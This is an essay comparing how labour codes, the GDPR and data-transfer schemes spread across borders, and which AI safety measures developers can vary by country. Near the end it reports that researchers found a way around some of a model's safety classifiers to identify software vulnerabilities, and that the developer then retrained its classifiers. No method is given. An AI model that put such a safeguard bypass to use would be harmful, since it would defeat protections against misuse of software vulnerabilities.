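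Brands or suppliers pay the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in ISO 14001 certification. Locke and colleagues cite the scandal over Ernst & Young's audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam. Bodies such as the Fair Labor Association, which represents both companies and activists, responded to such criticism by certifying auditors. Some campaigners replied that monitors must be completely independent of brands and factories. Other critics objected to the whole system because they thought it displaced unions and government inspectors. Its defenders answered that many governments lacked the capacity to inspect factories.

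### What happened at Nike's suppliers

Locke and colleagues analysed audits of Nike's suppliers from 1998 to 2005 and found that monitoring alone achieved little. Conditions improved significantly where suppliers also got help with scheduling work and raising quality and efficiency. This makes sense for working hours at least, because a factory that plans its production badly will need overtime to meet its deadlines even if auditors object.

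Factories that made much the same products under the same code also treated their workers very differently. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) reports that, in this research, compliance was highest in foreign-owned factories, in factories that Nike's staff visited often, and in countries with a strong rule of law. Workers' treatment under Nike's single worldwide code therefore depended partly on the country they worked in.

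*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) later tested whether better management improves conditions. Nike had encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste and delays. The study compared changes over time at more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries. Adopting lean methods was associated with a 15 percentage point fall in noncompliance with labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, but had no detectable effect on health and safety. Suppliers may therefore adopt some standards because they fit with running a more productive factory, but that motive can't be relied on to improve safety.

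The early hope was that consumers and activists could make private codes work where unions and regulators were weak. Distelhorst and Locke note in *Does Compliance Pay?* that later research found major violations persisting at exporters covered by these codes.

### Which countries' factories comply better

Toffel and colleagues used much broader data than the Nike studies. A large auditing company gave them its records on condition that they not name it. The records covered 44,383 audits at 21,836 factories in 47 countries from 2004 to 2009. Almost two-thirds of the audits took place in China, and 81% were for American buyers.

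The researchers counted violations of rules that apply in every country and industry, such as those on child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety. They left out union rights because the standards vary from place to place. The average audit listed 6.4 violations. The table gives the estimated difference in violations per audit, with other factors held constant.

| Difference between audits | Difference in violations recorded |
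|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country, one standard deviation higher | 1.71 fewer |
| Socially conscious attitudes in the buyer's country, one standard deviation higher | 0.99 fewer |
| Legal protection of union rights in the factory's country, one standard deviation higher | 0.41 fewer |
| ILO conventions the factory's country has ratified, one standard deviation higher | 0.28 fewer |
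| Income per head in the buyer's country, one standard deviation higher | 0.17 fewer |
| The buyer pays for the audit instead of the factory | 1.95 more |
| A vendor, agent or licensee pays instead of the factory | 1.79 more |

Of all the national characteristics, press freedom had the strongest association with fewer violations, equal to 27% of the average number. Toffel and colleagues suspect that a free press makes it easier to monitor factories and to damage the reputation of those that break the rules. The number of international campaign groups in a country had no significant association with violations. The result for ILO conventions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

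Factories followed the brands' codes more closely where the government also protected workers' rights, though the difference was modest. The codes were therefore weakest where workers most needed a substitute for the law. Potoski and Prakash similarly found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depended on domestic regulation.

I would put less weight on the result for buyers' home countries.

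The comparison is largely between American and German companies, which ordered the great majority of the audits. The measure of attitudes also came from survey questions about the environment and membership of consumer groups, and none of the questions was about workers.

Auditors recorded roughly two more violations when the buyer paid for the audit than when the factory did, a difference about as large as the one associated with press freedom. Factories whose buyers pay could have worse conditions, but it seems more likely that auditors are more lenient with factories that hire them. AI developers that pay outside evaluators give them the same incentive to be lenient.

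Differences between countries made up only about 8% of the variance in violations. The rest was between audits within the same country, so standards varied far more among factories under the same government than across jurisdictions.

Auditors also recorded 4.3 fewer violations at a factory's sixth or later audit than at its first. Some of this drop may reflect real improvement, but managers may also have learned what auditors look for, and buyers may have dropped the worst factories. Toffel and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the codes themselves improved conditions, because every factory in the data was subject to one.

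### Labour rights in law and in practice

A brand's code applies only to the factories that supply it. Greenhill and colleagues asked whether trade also changes labour rights across whole countries, as the California effect would predict. They studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, focusing on the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Each country had a law score from 0 to 28.5 and a practice score from 0 to 27.5, with higher scores for better protection. A legal ban on unions lowered the law score, and the murder of a union organiser lowered the practice score. The two scores were only weakly correlated.

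The researchers measured each country's exposure to its export markets' standards using a weighted average like the one Berliner and Prakash later used for ISO 14001. If the weighted average law score of a country's export markets rose from 22 to 24, the estimates imply that the country's own law score would be about 0.6 points higher three years later, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same rise in its export markets' practice scores would raise its own practice score by less than 0.3 points.

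The effect on laws was statistically significant after one, two and three years. The effect on practice was significant only after three years, and it disappeared when the researchers allowed for cultural ties between countries, or for changes that affected all countries in the same year. A country's total trade had no significant effect on either score.

Importers might prefer to buy from countries that already respect labour rights, which would produce the same pattern. Greenhill and colleagues checked this by replacing each country's actual exports with the amount predicted from factors such as the distance between trading partners, the size of their economies and whether they share a language. The results were much the same.

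The gap between law and practice is what one would expect if governments respond to foreign pressure with as little effort as possible. A labour law is easier to pass than to enforce, and foreign buyers can check a statute more easily than conditions inside a factory. Similarly, countries in trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions tended to have stronger labour laws, but their practice was no better.

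Average labour rights declined slightly over the period in both rich and developing countries. Export markets with strong labour rights may therefore have slowed the decline in some countries, but they did not lead to a general improvement.

Cambodia did better in practice under an agreement that ran from 1999 to 2004. The United States let it export more textiles in return for a guarantee that it would enforce its own labour laws. Outsiders checked the factories, and ILO monitors oversaw the arrangement together with the manufacturers' association, campaign groups and American buyers. Greenhill and colleagues cite studies that found a high level of respect for workers' rights, though compliance was incomplete. Several American buyers increased their imports.

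### The Accord and the Alliance

Bangladesh exports more clothing than any country except China. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, points out that many large buyers were already monitoring their suppliers in Bangladesh through their own programmes. After the collapse, Western buyers came under pressure to act together.

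European buyers and labour unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which subjected the buyers to legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' participation and the arbitration clause, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The pledge that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024 is closer to the Alliance in that it gave no outside party a right to arbitration.

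The Alliance's 29 members, including Walmart, Target, Costco and Gap, accounted for most North American clothing imports from Bangladesh. Their agreement ran for five years and covered between 600 and 700 factories with 1.21 million workers. Every supplier had to take part in building-safety audits, repairs and training. A factory that failed to comply lost its business with all the members at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories this way. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, and 22 of its members joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023.

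Where a brand came from therefore influenced what it promised and to whom, but the difference mattered less inside the factories. The two groups coordinated with each other, the government and the ILO, and together oversaw many aspects of safety in 60–70% of the sector. The government was responsible for the rest.

Both groups also promised to enforce the same Bangladeshi law. In July 2013, under intense foreign pressure, the government required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committees had to meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

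The ILO had included safety committees in a convention in 1981, and 117 countries had laws on them by 2015, so this was not simply an American or European rule spreading abroad. In Bangladesh, the buyers made factories follow a rule that was already widespread on paper.

### A randomised trial of enforcement

Boudreau tested whether that enforcement worked. The Alliance was introducing its committee programme in stages, so she could choose at random which factories went first. Of 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, 41 entered the programme in 2017 and 2018, while the other 43 waited until the study ended.

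All of the factories already had a committee, at least on paper. The programme gave two workers and two managers from each committee two days of training. The committee then planned the activities the law required, and for six months it had to send the Alliance evidence of each activity within days of completing it. The Alliance checked through calls, emails and visits, some unannounced. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

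Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the factories that were still waiting. Committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking care fell by 15–16%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly because factories reported more minor ones, which may mean workers had become more willing to speak up.

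These improvements were small, but Boudreau found no evidence of lower wages or employment, and her estimates rule out all but small losses in productivity. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, factories in the programme still complied better with the law and scored higher on safety, though the safety difference was no longer statistically significant.

The gains came mostly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The Nike research also found that pressure works better when a supplier is able to respond.

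No worker died in an accident at any of the factories during the study, so the trial can't show whether committees prevent deaths. The factories that were waiting also remained in the Alliance's other programmes, including building repairs. Boudreau therefore measured what stricter enforcement of one rule added, and the Alliance's overall effect could have been much larger.

### Wages after the reforms

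In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2020), Bossavie, Cho and Heath studied garment workers across Bangladesh. They explain on VoxEU that they used six rounds of the country's labour force survey, from 2003 to 2016, to compare garment workers with workers in a combination of other industries that resembled the garment industry in wages, working conditions and other outcomes.

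According to the website Evidensia's summary of *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, working conditions improved and women's wages rose at first, but by 2016 the reforms had reduced women's wages by 20%. Weaker evidence suggested that women had also become 19 percentage points less likely to have a contract. The researchers attribute this to the cost of better conditions, such as sick leave, many of which women used more than men did. Employers recovered the cost by paying less to women who earned more than the new minimum wage.

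This does not necessarily contradict Boudreau's finding that wages did not fall. She studied one inexpensive programme for less than a year, whereas Bossavie and colleagues studied all the reforms after Rana Plaza, including a higher minimum wage, over about three years. But it means that better compliance with a safety standard is not enough to show that workers were better off overall, because employers may have met the standard partly at the workers' expense.

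### Whether enforceable contracts made the difference

One reading is that codes failed because nobody could enforce them, and that the standard reached Bangladeshi factories only when brands signed binding contracts. Good evidence supports the first claim. Audits alone did little at Nike's suppliers. Boudreau also cites a study of Gap's suppliers by Amengual and Distelhorst, who found that a failing audit grade improved compliance if it came with a threat to reduce orders.

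The Alliance's members had refused binding arbitration with unions, yet they suspended 179 factories, and Boudreau's trial took place among their suppliers. Arbitration was therefore not necessary to make factories comply. The threat of losing many customers at once seems to have been enough, and a single brand can't make that threat through its own code.

Arbitration might still help hold brands to their promises. A brand that loses interest in safety has much less to fear from its suppliers than they have to fear from it. When the Alliance's agreement expired, 7 of its 29 members did not join the successor. A contract with unions could make it harder for a brand to stop paying attention to safety during the contract's term, although it would not oblige the brand to sign another. Boudreau's trial can't settle whether arbitration has this effect, because it included no factories that supplied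 only Accord members.

Campaigns against foreign brands can also raise wages by prompting a change in domestic law. In Indonesia, according to research by Harrison and Scorse that Boudreau cites, campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led the government to raise the minimum wage. Real wages rose considerably, with some costs to firms and no significant effect on employment.

Bangladesh may also be of limited use as a model. Clothing made up 81% of its exports in 2016, and two groups of buyers covered well over half the sector, so few factories could afford to lose them. The deaths at Rana Plaza had put those buyers under public pressure, and Western governments had withdrawn trade benefits from the country. In an industry with scattered customers and no such disaster, buyers would have much less reason to act together and suppliers would have much less reason to comply.

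Evidence from Cambodia suggests that dependence on foreign buyers mattered more than the disaster. Cambodian factories improved under a trade agreement that offered more exports as a reward, and textiles and clothing brought in 80% of the country's export earnings. The evidence from both countries doesn't show that the same methods would work on suppliers who could easily sell to someone else.

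## Data protection: what companies did outside Europe after the GDPR

An online service controls how it handles its users' data, whereas a clothing brand can only press its suppliers to treat workers better. The service can usually tell which country a user is in, so it can offer Europeans rights that it denies to everyone else. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, companies around the world had to decide whether to make that distinction. Bradford and others expected many of them to apply the European rules worldwide, because treating users differently would cost too much. Researchers have since tested that prediction by examining companies' privacy policies and the tracking software on their websites.

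### What the GDPR requires and whom it binds

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to collect this data, and should collect no more than it needs for a legitimate purpose. People have the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have it corrected or deleted, and to take a copy to another service. They can also object to some uses and complain to a regulator.

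Much larger fines gave companies a reason to pay attention. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that before the GDPR, the maximum fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 across member states. It is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Facebook, with 2017 revenue of about $41 billion, 4% was roughly $1.6 billion.

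A company in the EU must follow the GDPR for all its users, wherever they live. A company elsewhere must follow it for people in the EU if it offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour. Regulators judge whether a company is making such an offer partly by its website's language, currency and marketing, so many foreign companies could not be sure at first whether the law covered them. The law does not apply when both the company and the user are outside the EU, so an American service that gives Americans the same rights as Europeans is doing more than the law requires.

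### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the rights "at the heart of GDPR" to its consumer customers worldwide. Julie Brill, its deputy general counsel, listed the rights to know what data Microsoft collected, to correct it, to delete it and to take it elsewhere. Customers could use these rights through an online dashboard. A year later Microsoft reported that more than 18 million people had used its privacy tools, and that Americans were the largest group. The figure is some evidence that Microsoft's practice changed, but it doesn't show how fully the company met each request.

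Facebook changed its terms in a way that limited the GDPR's reach. Its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its international headquarters in Ireland, so the law would have protected almost 1.9 billion people. Reuters reported that the company planned to keep only its European users, roughly 400 million people, on the Irish terms and move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to contracts with the American company (Ingram, 2018).

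Facebook played down the change to its user terms. SBS News' *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018) quotes the company as saying, "We apply the same privacy protections everywhere." Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told Reuters that the company would apply the EU law globally "in spirit", but he did not commit to it as a worldwide standard.

Even if Facebook had kept its word in full, European regulators could no longer have enforced the GDPR on behalf of a user in Kenya or fined Facebook up to 4% of its turnover for mistreating that user. Facebook also treated users outside the EU differently, turning on facial recognition for them automatically (Frankenreiter 2022, *Cost-Based California Effects*).

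Microsoft's record was also mixed. LinkedIn, which Microsoft had owned since 2016, moved its non-European users from Irish to American terms in the same month as Microsoft's announcement. A company can thus give more users the protections of a foreign rule while limiting who can enforce them.

### What companies promised American users

To find out which of these responses was typical, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. There were 357 sites popular in the United States whose owners were based outside the EU. The other 336 were German and British sites, or versions of foreign sites aimed at Europeans. He used the policies each site showed to local visitors.

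In a software comparison of privacy policies from April and July 2018, the average American policy had grown by 16.7% and the average European one by 59.6%. More than a third of the American policies had gained no new text. Of the 67 services whose American and European policies could be compared directly, 33 had added noticeably more new text to the European version.

Companies that changed their privacy policies after the GDPR didn't necessarily give Americans new rights. Pinterest put the GDPR's rights into the policy that Americans saw, but reserved them for users in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policies for its European sites and left the American one alone. WhatsApp did much the same, although Facebook owned it. Frankenreiter therefore had a sample of policies checked by hand against nine of the GDPR's requirements, with separate scores for what each policy promised Europeans and Americans.

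By October 2018, the 150 American sites in this sample met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for American users. Only 10 sites (6.7%) met more than half of the requirements for Americans, compared with 52 (34.7%) for Europeans, and 58 sites explicitly favoured Europeans. The law had some effect on Americans, since 44 sites improved their protection after April and only 10 reduced it. But few companies gave Americans close to the full set of European rights.

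Davis and Marotta-Wurgler (2019), in *Contracting for Personal Data*, found a more favourable result. They compared the privacy policies that 194 firms offered American consumers in 2014 and in August 2018, using 28 terms on matters such as security and data sharing. On average, the terms that the GDPR regulates became more protective, while the others became less protective. For example, firms became less likely to tell customers that they could complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Most firms revised their policies around the time the GDPR took effect, so the GDPR is the most likely cause of the changes, although other things may also have changed between 2014 and 2018.

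Their later study of 177 firms suggests an even wider spill-over. In a 2024 interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, they said that 75% of the firms used exactly the same policy language for Europeans and Americans. This seems to contradict Frankenreiter's finding that many companies treat the two groups differently.

The two results are closer than they look. Of Frankenreiter's 150 sites, 58 favoured Europeans and 92 (61%) did not. Only 10 sites met more than half of the requirements for Americans, so at least 82 of those 92 met no more than half for either group. A single policy can therefore offer weak protection to everyone. It can also give different readers different rights, as a clause in Pinterest's does. For both reasons, the share of companies with a single policy is a poor measure of how far European protection spread. I would give more weight to the number of rights that Americans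 could use.

### Why some companies treated everyone alike

If companies gave all users the same rights to avoid the cost of treating them separately, sites with a larger share of European visitors should be more likely to do so, since they would save less by offering weaker rights elsewhere. Small sites should also be more likely to do so than large ones, because a large site can spread the fixed cost of a second system over more users.

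Frankenreiter tested both predictions on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. The share of European visitors had no significant effect. Larger sites were more likely to offer everyone the same rights, the opposite of what was predicted. In his model, the estimated chance was 23.5% for an online shop with 22 million monthly visits and 40.2% for a similar shop with 113 million. For a dating or adult site with 22 million visits, it was 80.6%.

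Customer demand is the more plausible explanation for dating sites, because their customers have an unusually strong interest in discretion and the sites have no obvious difficulty telling Americans from Europeans. Large companies may also have worried about their reputations, or hoped to persuade American legislators that no new law was needed. Four of the five largest online services, including Google and Facebook, adopted global policies, and they were also under the most political scrutiny. The estimates cover only 70 sites, so they are rough and can't separate these motives, but they do count against the idea that the companies had no affordable alternative.

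Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that the strongest predictor of a spill-over was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested to NYU Law that European staff may convince their American colleagues that the GDPR is "a big deal". That would be diffusion through a company's own staff, which the cost-based theory leaves out. But a firm with a European office may also be less sure where its legal duties end, so some of what looks like goodwill could be caution. Cost did matter for individual terms, since firms were more likely to offer Americans the rights that were cheap to provide.

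A company that extends rights by choice can take them back. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 Airbnb changed the policy to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### Trackers on websites

Privacy policies may not describe what companies do. The privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed thought that companies rarely treated users better than their policies promised, but companies could still treat them worse. The claims in a policy are also not always reliable. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, examined 249 policies and found that 27% claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline, but those policies were generally inconsistent with it.

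Peukert and colleagues studied conduct directly, using records of 110,706 websites' contacts with other companies' servers, taken roughly every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. Web pages often contact these servers as they load, to fetch advertisements, measure traffic or play videos. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor, and the other company may store a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same device later. The table shows the estimated change immediately after the GDPR took effect, after allowing for the existing trend.

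| Website owner | Audience | GDPR applies | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the law did not cover also cut back, though by less than a third as much as European sites with European audiences. Some may have acted out of caution because the boundary of the law was unclear. The researchers also had to infer each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic. The GDPR could have influenced any website, so the estimates depend on the timing of the change.

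The reduction outside the EU did not last. These sites' cookie use was back to its earlier level by October 2018, and by November they contacted more outside domains than just before the law took effect. The fall in cookies lasted in the groups that the law covered. Cookie use then dropped in all four groups around the time Safari and Firefox began blocking many cookies. The browser makers' change may thus have done more for users outside Europe than the spillover from the GDPR.

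Less popular websites made most of the cuts in tracking, whereas Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to extend legal rights. A big company can afford staff to answer requests for data and may gain goodwill by offering to do so. For a small website, removing a tracker may be the easiest way to avoid legal risk, because the GDPR can make the site jointly liable for what the tracking company does.

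The findings also depend on what each study measured. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found wide changes in wording, Frankenreiter found few new rights, and Peukert and colleagues found a small change in practice that soon faded. A company can limit the right to deletion to Europeans by adding one sentence to its policy. If it removes a tracker from its site's code, the tracker disappears for every visitor unless the company builds a way to tell them apart. That isn't very hard either, and Frankenreiter cites a study by Dabrowski and colleagues in which many websites used cookies differently for visitors inside and outside the EU.

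### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The EU also influenced American companies by controlling what data could leave Europe. Schwartz and Peifer's *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law* describes the EU's strict limits on transfers to any country without sufficient privacy protection, including the United States. These limits threatened a large trade. American exports of digitally deliverable services to the EU were worth more than $140 billion in 2012, according to Campbell Law Observer's *U.S. Is No Longer a Safe Harbor for EU Data*.

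In 2000 the EU and the United States agreed on a scheme called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive personal data from Europe if it promised to follow a set of privacy principles, on matters such as notice, security and access, and certified each year to the US Department of Commerce that it did so. No American law required companies to join, and those that did assessed their own compliance or hired someone to do it. More than 4,000 had joined by 2015.

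American law could still hold companies to their privacy promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy or the privacy principles it publicly claims to follow. The FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 covered several alleged violations, including how the company obtained consent for facial recognition. Section 5 could presumably also apply to an AI developer that misleads customers about its safety testing, though it would not require the developer to do any testing.

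Enforcement under Safe Harbor was weak. In 2008 the consultant Chris Connolly examined the nearly 1,600 organisations on the official list and found that only 348 met even the basic requirements. The FTC brought its first cases the following year. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler cite research by Marotta-Wurgler and Svirsky, which found that when the FTC acted against one firm, others with similar violations in their policies were unlikely to revise them.

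Yet the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor mainly because of what the American government did. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed the extent of American surveillance. The disclosures had their biggest impact in Europe, according to *Privacy Wars* (Propp, 2020). Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained about Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States. In October 2015 the court declared the scheme invalid because American national security law took precedence over the companies' promises, and Europeans had no legal remedy if intelligence agencies obtained their data.

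Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. Companies still certified themselves, but under stricter principles, and the United States appointed an ombudsperson to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. More than 5,000 companies had joined by July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down this scheme as well. The court held that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders. Companies could not have solved either problem by improving their own conduct.

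The third scheme, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance and creates a special court for complaints. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. At the start of 2026 the framework was still in force and the appeal was pending. The framework is not very secure, because a later president can revoke the executive order. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the board that oversees the surveillance safeguards, leaving it without a quorum.

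### Apple's iCloud in China

Governments can also make a company split its standard by demanding weaker protection. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires some companies to store Chinese users' data inside the country. In February 2018, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province took over running iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for mainland Chinese accounts. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the law to iCloud.

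Apple also moved the encryption keys for these accounts to China. Reuters reported at the time that Apple had previously kept the keys in the United States, so Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get a user's files. After the move, they could use Chinese law. Apple told Reuters it had not given the authorities the contents of any account between mid-2013 and mid-2017, despite 176 requests. The New York Times reported in 2021 that, according to Apple, it had since provided the contents of an undisclosed number of accounts in nine cases. Apple maintained it still controlled the keys and had not compromised its users' security.

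Apple had to either split iCloud or stop offering it in China, one of its largest markets. A single standard that met China's demand would have put every customer's files within reach of the Chinese state, which customers and governments elsewhere would hardly have accepted. The cost of running two systems therefore can't have determined Apple's choice.

In May 2018 Apple introduced a website where people in the EU could download the data it held about them, and in October it extended the service to the United States. No government objected to the extension. But democratic governments, too, sometimes press for weaker protection, as authoritarian ones do. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government demanded access to encrypted data.

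### Governments that copied the law

European privacy rules have spread much further through legislation than through companies' choices. By early 2023, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with data privacy laws, and many of those laws drew on European models. In 2018, Brazil passed a law similar to the GDPR. Switzerland brought its law into line with the GDPR in 2023, according to *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies.

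Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, attributes this spread to the growing appeal of European ideas about privacy and to a legal model that other countries can easily adapt. Trade is another reason, because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to countries whose laws it judges adequate. Corporate lobbying, which Bradford considers important, may also have contributed. In March 2019 Zuckerberg called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR, which Facebook already had to follow in Europe.

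The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but its states have a domestic model besides the GDPR in California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020. *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, by Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, describes the Californian law as a rival to the GDPR in setting the new standard. Microsoft promised to honour the Californian law's core rights throughout the country, as it had done with the GDPR's.

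It is unclear whether companies make legislation more likely when they voluntarily extend GDPR protections outside Europe. Davis told NYU Law that doing so could make a federal law easier to pass, because companies would already be used to the rules, or could "take some of the wind out of the sails of reformers".

The difference is considerable for users, because Airbnb could withdraw a right from Americans by editing a paragraph, but not from people whose own law guaranteed that right. A copied law may still change little if nobody enforces it, as with the labour laws that developing countries passed under pressure from their export markets. *Automated Boilerplate* notes that many countries have copied EU provisions, but that little empirical evidence exists on what those copies achieve.

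## Which AI safety measures can differ from country to country

An AI developer may keep one worldwide standard for some of its safety promises and several standards for others, because some measures are harder to vary by country. A privacy policy can give Europeans and Americans different rights in a single document, but removing dangerous biology from the training data for only one country would require training a second model. Most parts of a safety framework fall between these two cases in difficulty.

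### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung also forecast which rules in the draft AI Act companies would apply worldwide. They put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more and expected most large companies to stay in the EU market. They thought that whether those companies sold the compliant product elsewhere would depend largely on how early the EU and non-EU versions had to split, which they called early forking.

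A developer chooses a design, collects data, trains a model, fine-tunes it (adjusts it with further training), tests it and offers it through an app or website. If a rule requires a change in the data, a company that makes the change for only one market has to maintain two versions of everything that follows, so a single compliant product is usually cheaper. Limiting a change at the last stage to one market costs very little. Tesla, for example, complied with a European rule on driver assistance by restricting Autopilot there through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

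Whether a safety measure differs between countries also depends on whether its cost rises with the number of customers. A study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that has paid this for Europe can extend the system to other markets fairly cheaply. Human oversight costs more as a company gains customers, because it needs more staff. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report.

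Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected rules on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread through companies' own choices. They thought rules on training data might spread too, unless the EU insisted on European data, which would force companies to split their products. They were less sure about general-purpose models, because the first draft of the Act did not cover them and nobody knew whether developers could meet rules for them by fine-tuning or filtering a finished model.

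The forecast dealt mainly with uses such as hiring and medical devices, but the same reasoning about costs applies to safety frameworks.

### Measures that belong to the model

Filtering training data differently for one country would require developers to create a separate model earlier in development than any other safety measure would. OpenAI removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Filtering can be cheap, but a version for one country would need its own training run. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020, and frontier models now cost far more.

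Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, comes after initial training and is easier to vary by country. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese original avoided, such as questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A developer could make regional versions of its own model in the same way, though it would have to test and maintain each one.

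Each model needs testing for dangerous capabilities only once, because a model that can help someone make a weapon in Canada can also do so in Kenya. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations help test its safeguards. This took thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The testing also benefited customers in countries that took no part. A company can still choose which governments see a model early, and later that month Anthropic promised the American government expanded access before release.

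The cost of protecting a model's weights depends on how many sites hold a copy. A developer could guard its data centres in one country less carefully than those in another, but a thief needs only one copy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, but a limit like that does little good if another site with a copy has none.

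Limits on internal use depend on where a developer's staff work and hardly at all on where its customers live. They can still differ between employees of the same company. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, even those in the United States.

### Filters and account checks

Developers have far more freedom with a hosted service, where the weights stay on their servers and users send in requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable is for general use and has strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported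 the same arrangement for the next versions in September.

Anthropic already applies two standards to one model, depending on how much it trusts the customer. It could use the same method to apply different standards in different countries.

Restricting access by nationality is difficult when a developer can't reliably check it. On 12 June 2026, the American government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. It was acting in response to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable did not return until 1 July.

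Siegmann and Anderljung had expected companies to identify customers cheaply, for instance by their IP addresses. An IP address can show a customer's location but not their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. If they build such controls, the next order of this kind may split a service by nationality instead of shutting it down.

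Anthropic relaunched Fable with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It applied the classifier worldwide, although only the American government had demanded action. A classifier for American users alone would have protected Americans very little, because a hacker in another country can attack an American company and anyone can disguise their location. This probably explains the worldwide release better than the cost of separate versions does. Privacy rights are different, because a right that a company grants only to Europeans still protects Europeans.

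A government that worries about severe misuse thus has reason to demand a worldwide filter, however cheaply the company could supply a local one.

### Staged release

Access to Mythos differed by country. Anthropic first offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Early on, Germany's cybersecurity office held talks with Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder.

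Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join the programme. The American order came on 12 June, and on 26 June the American government approved renewed access for some American organisations. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that, according to the European Commission on 1 July, ENISA had been invited but still did not have access. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, but Techzine noted that it did not have the newer version, 5.1.

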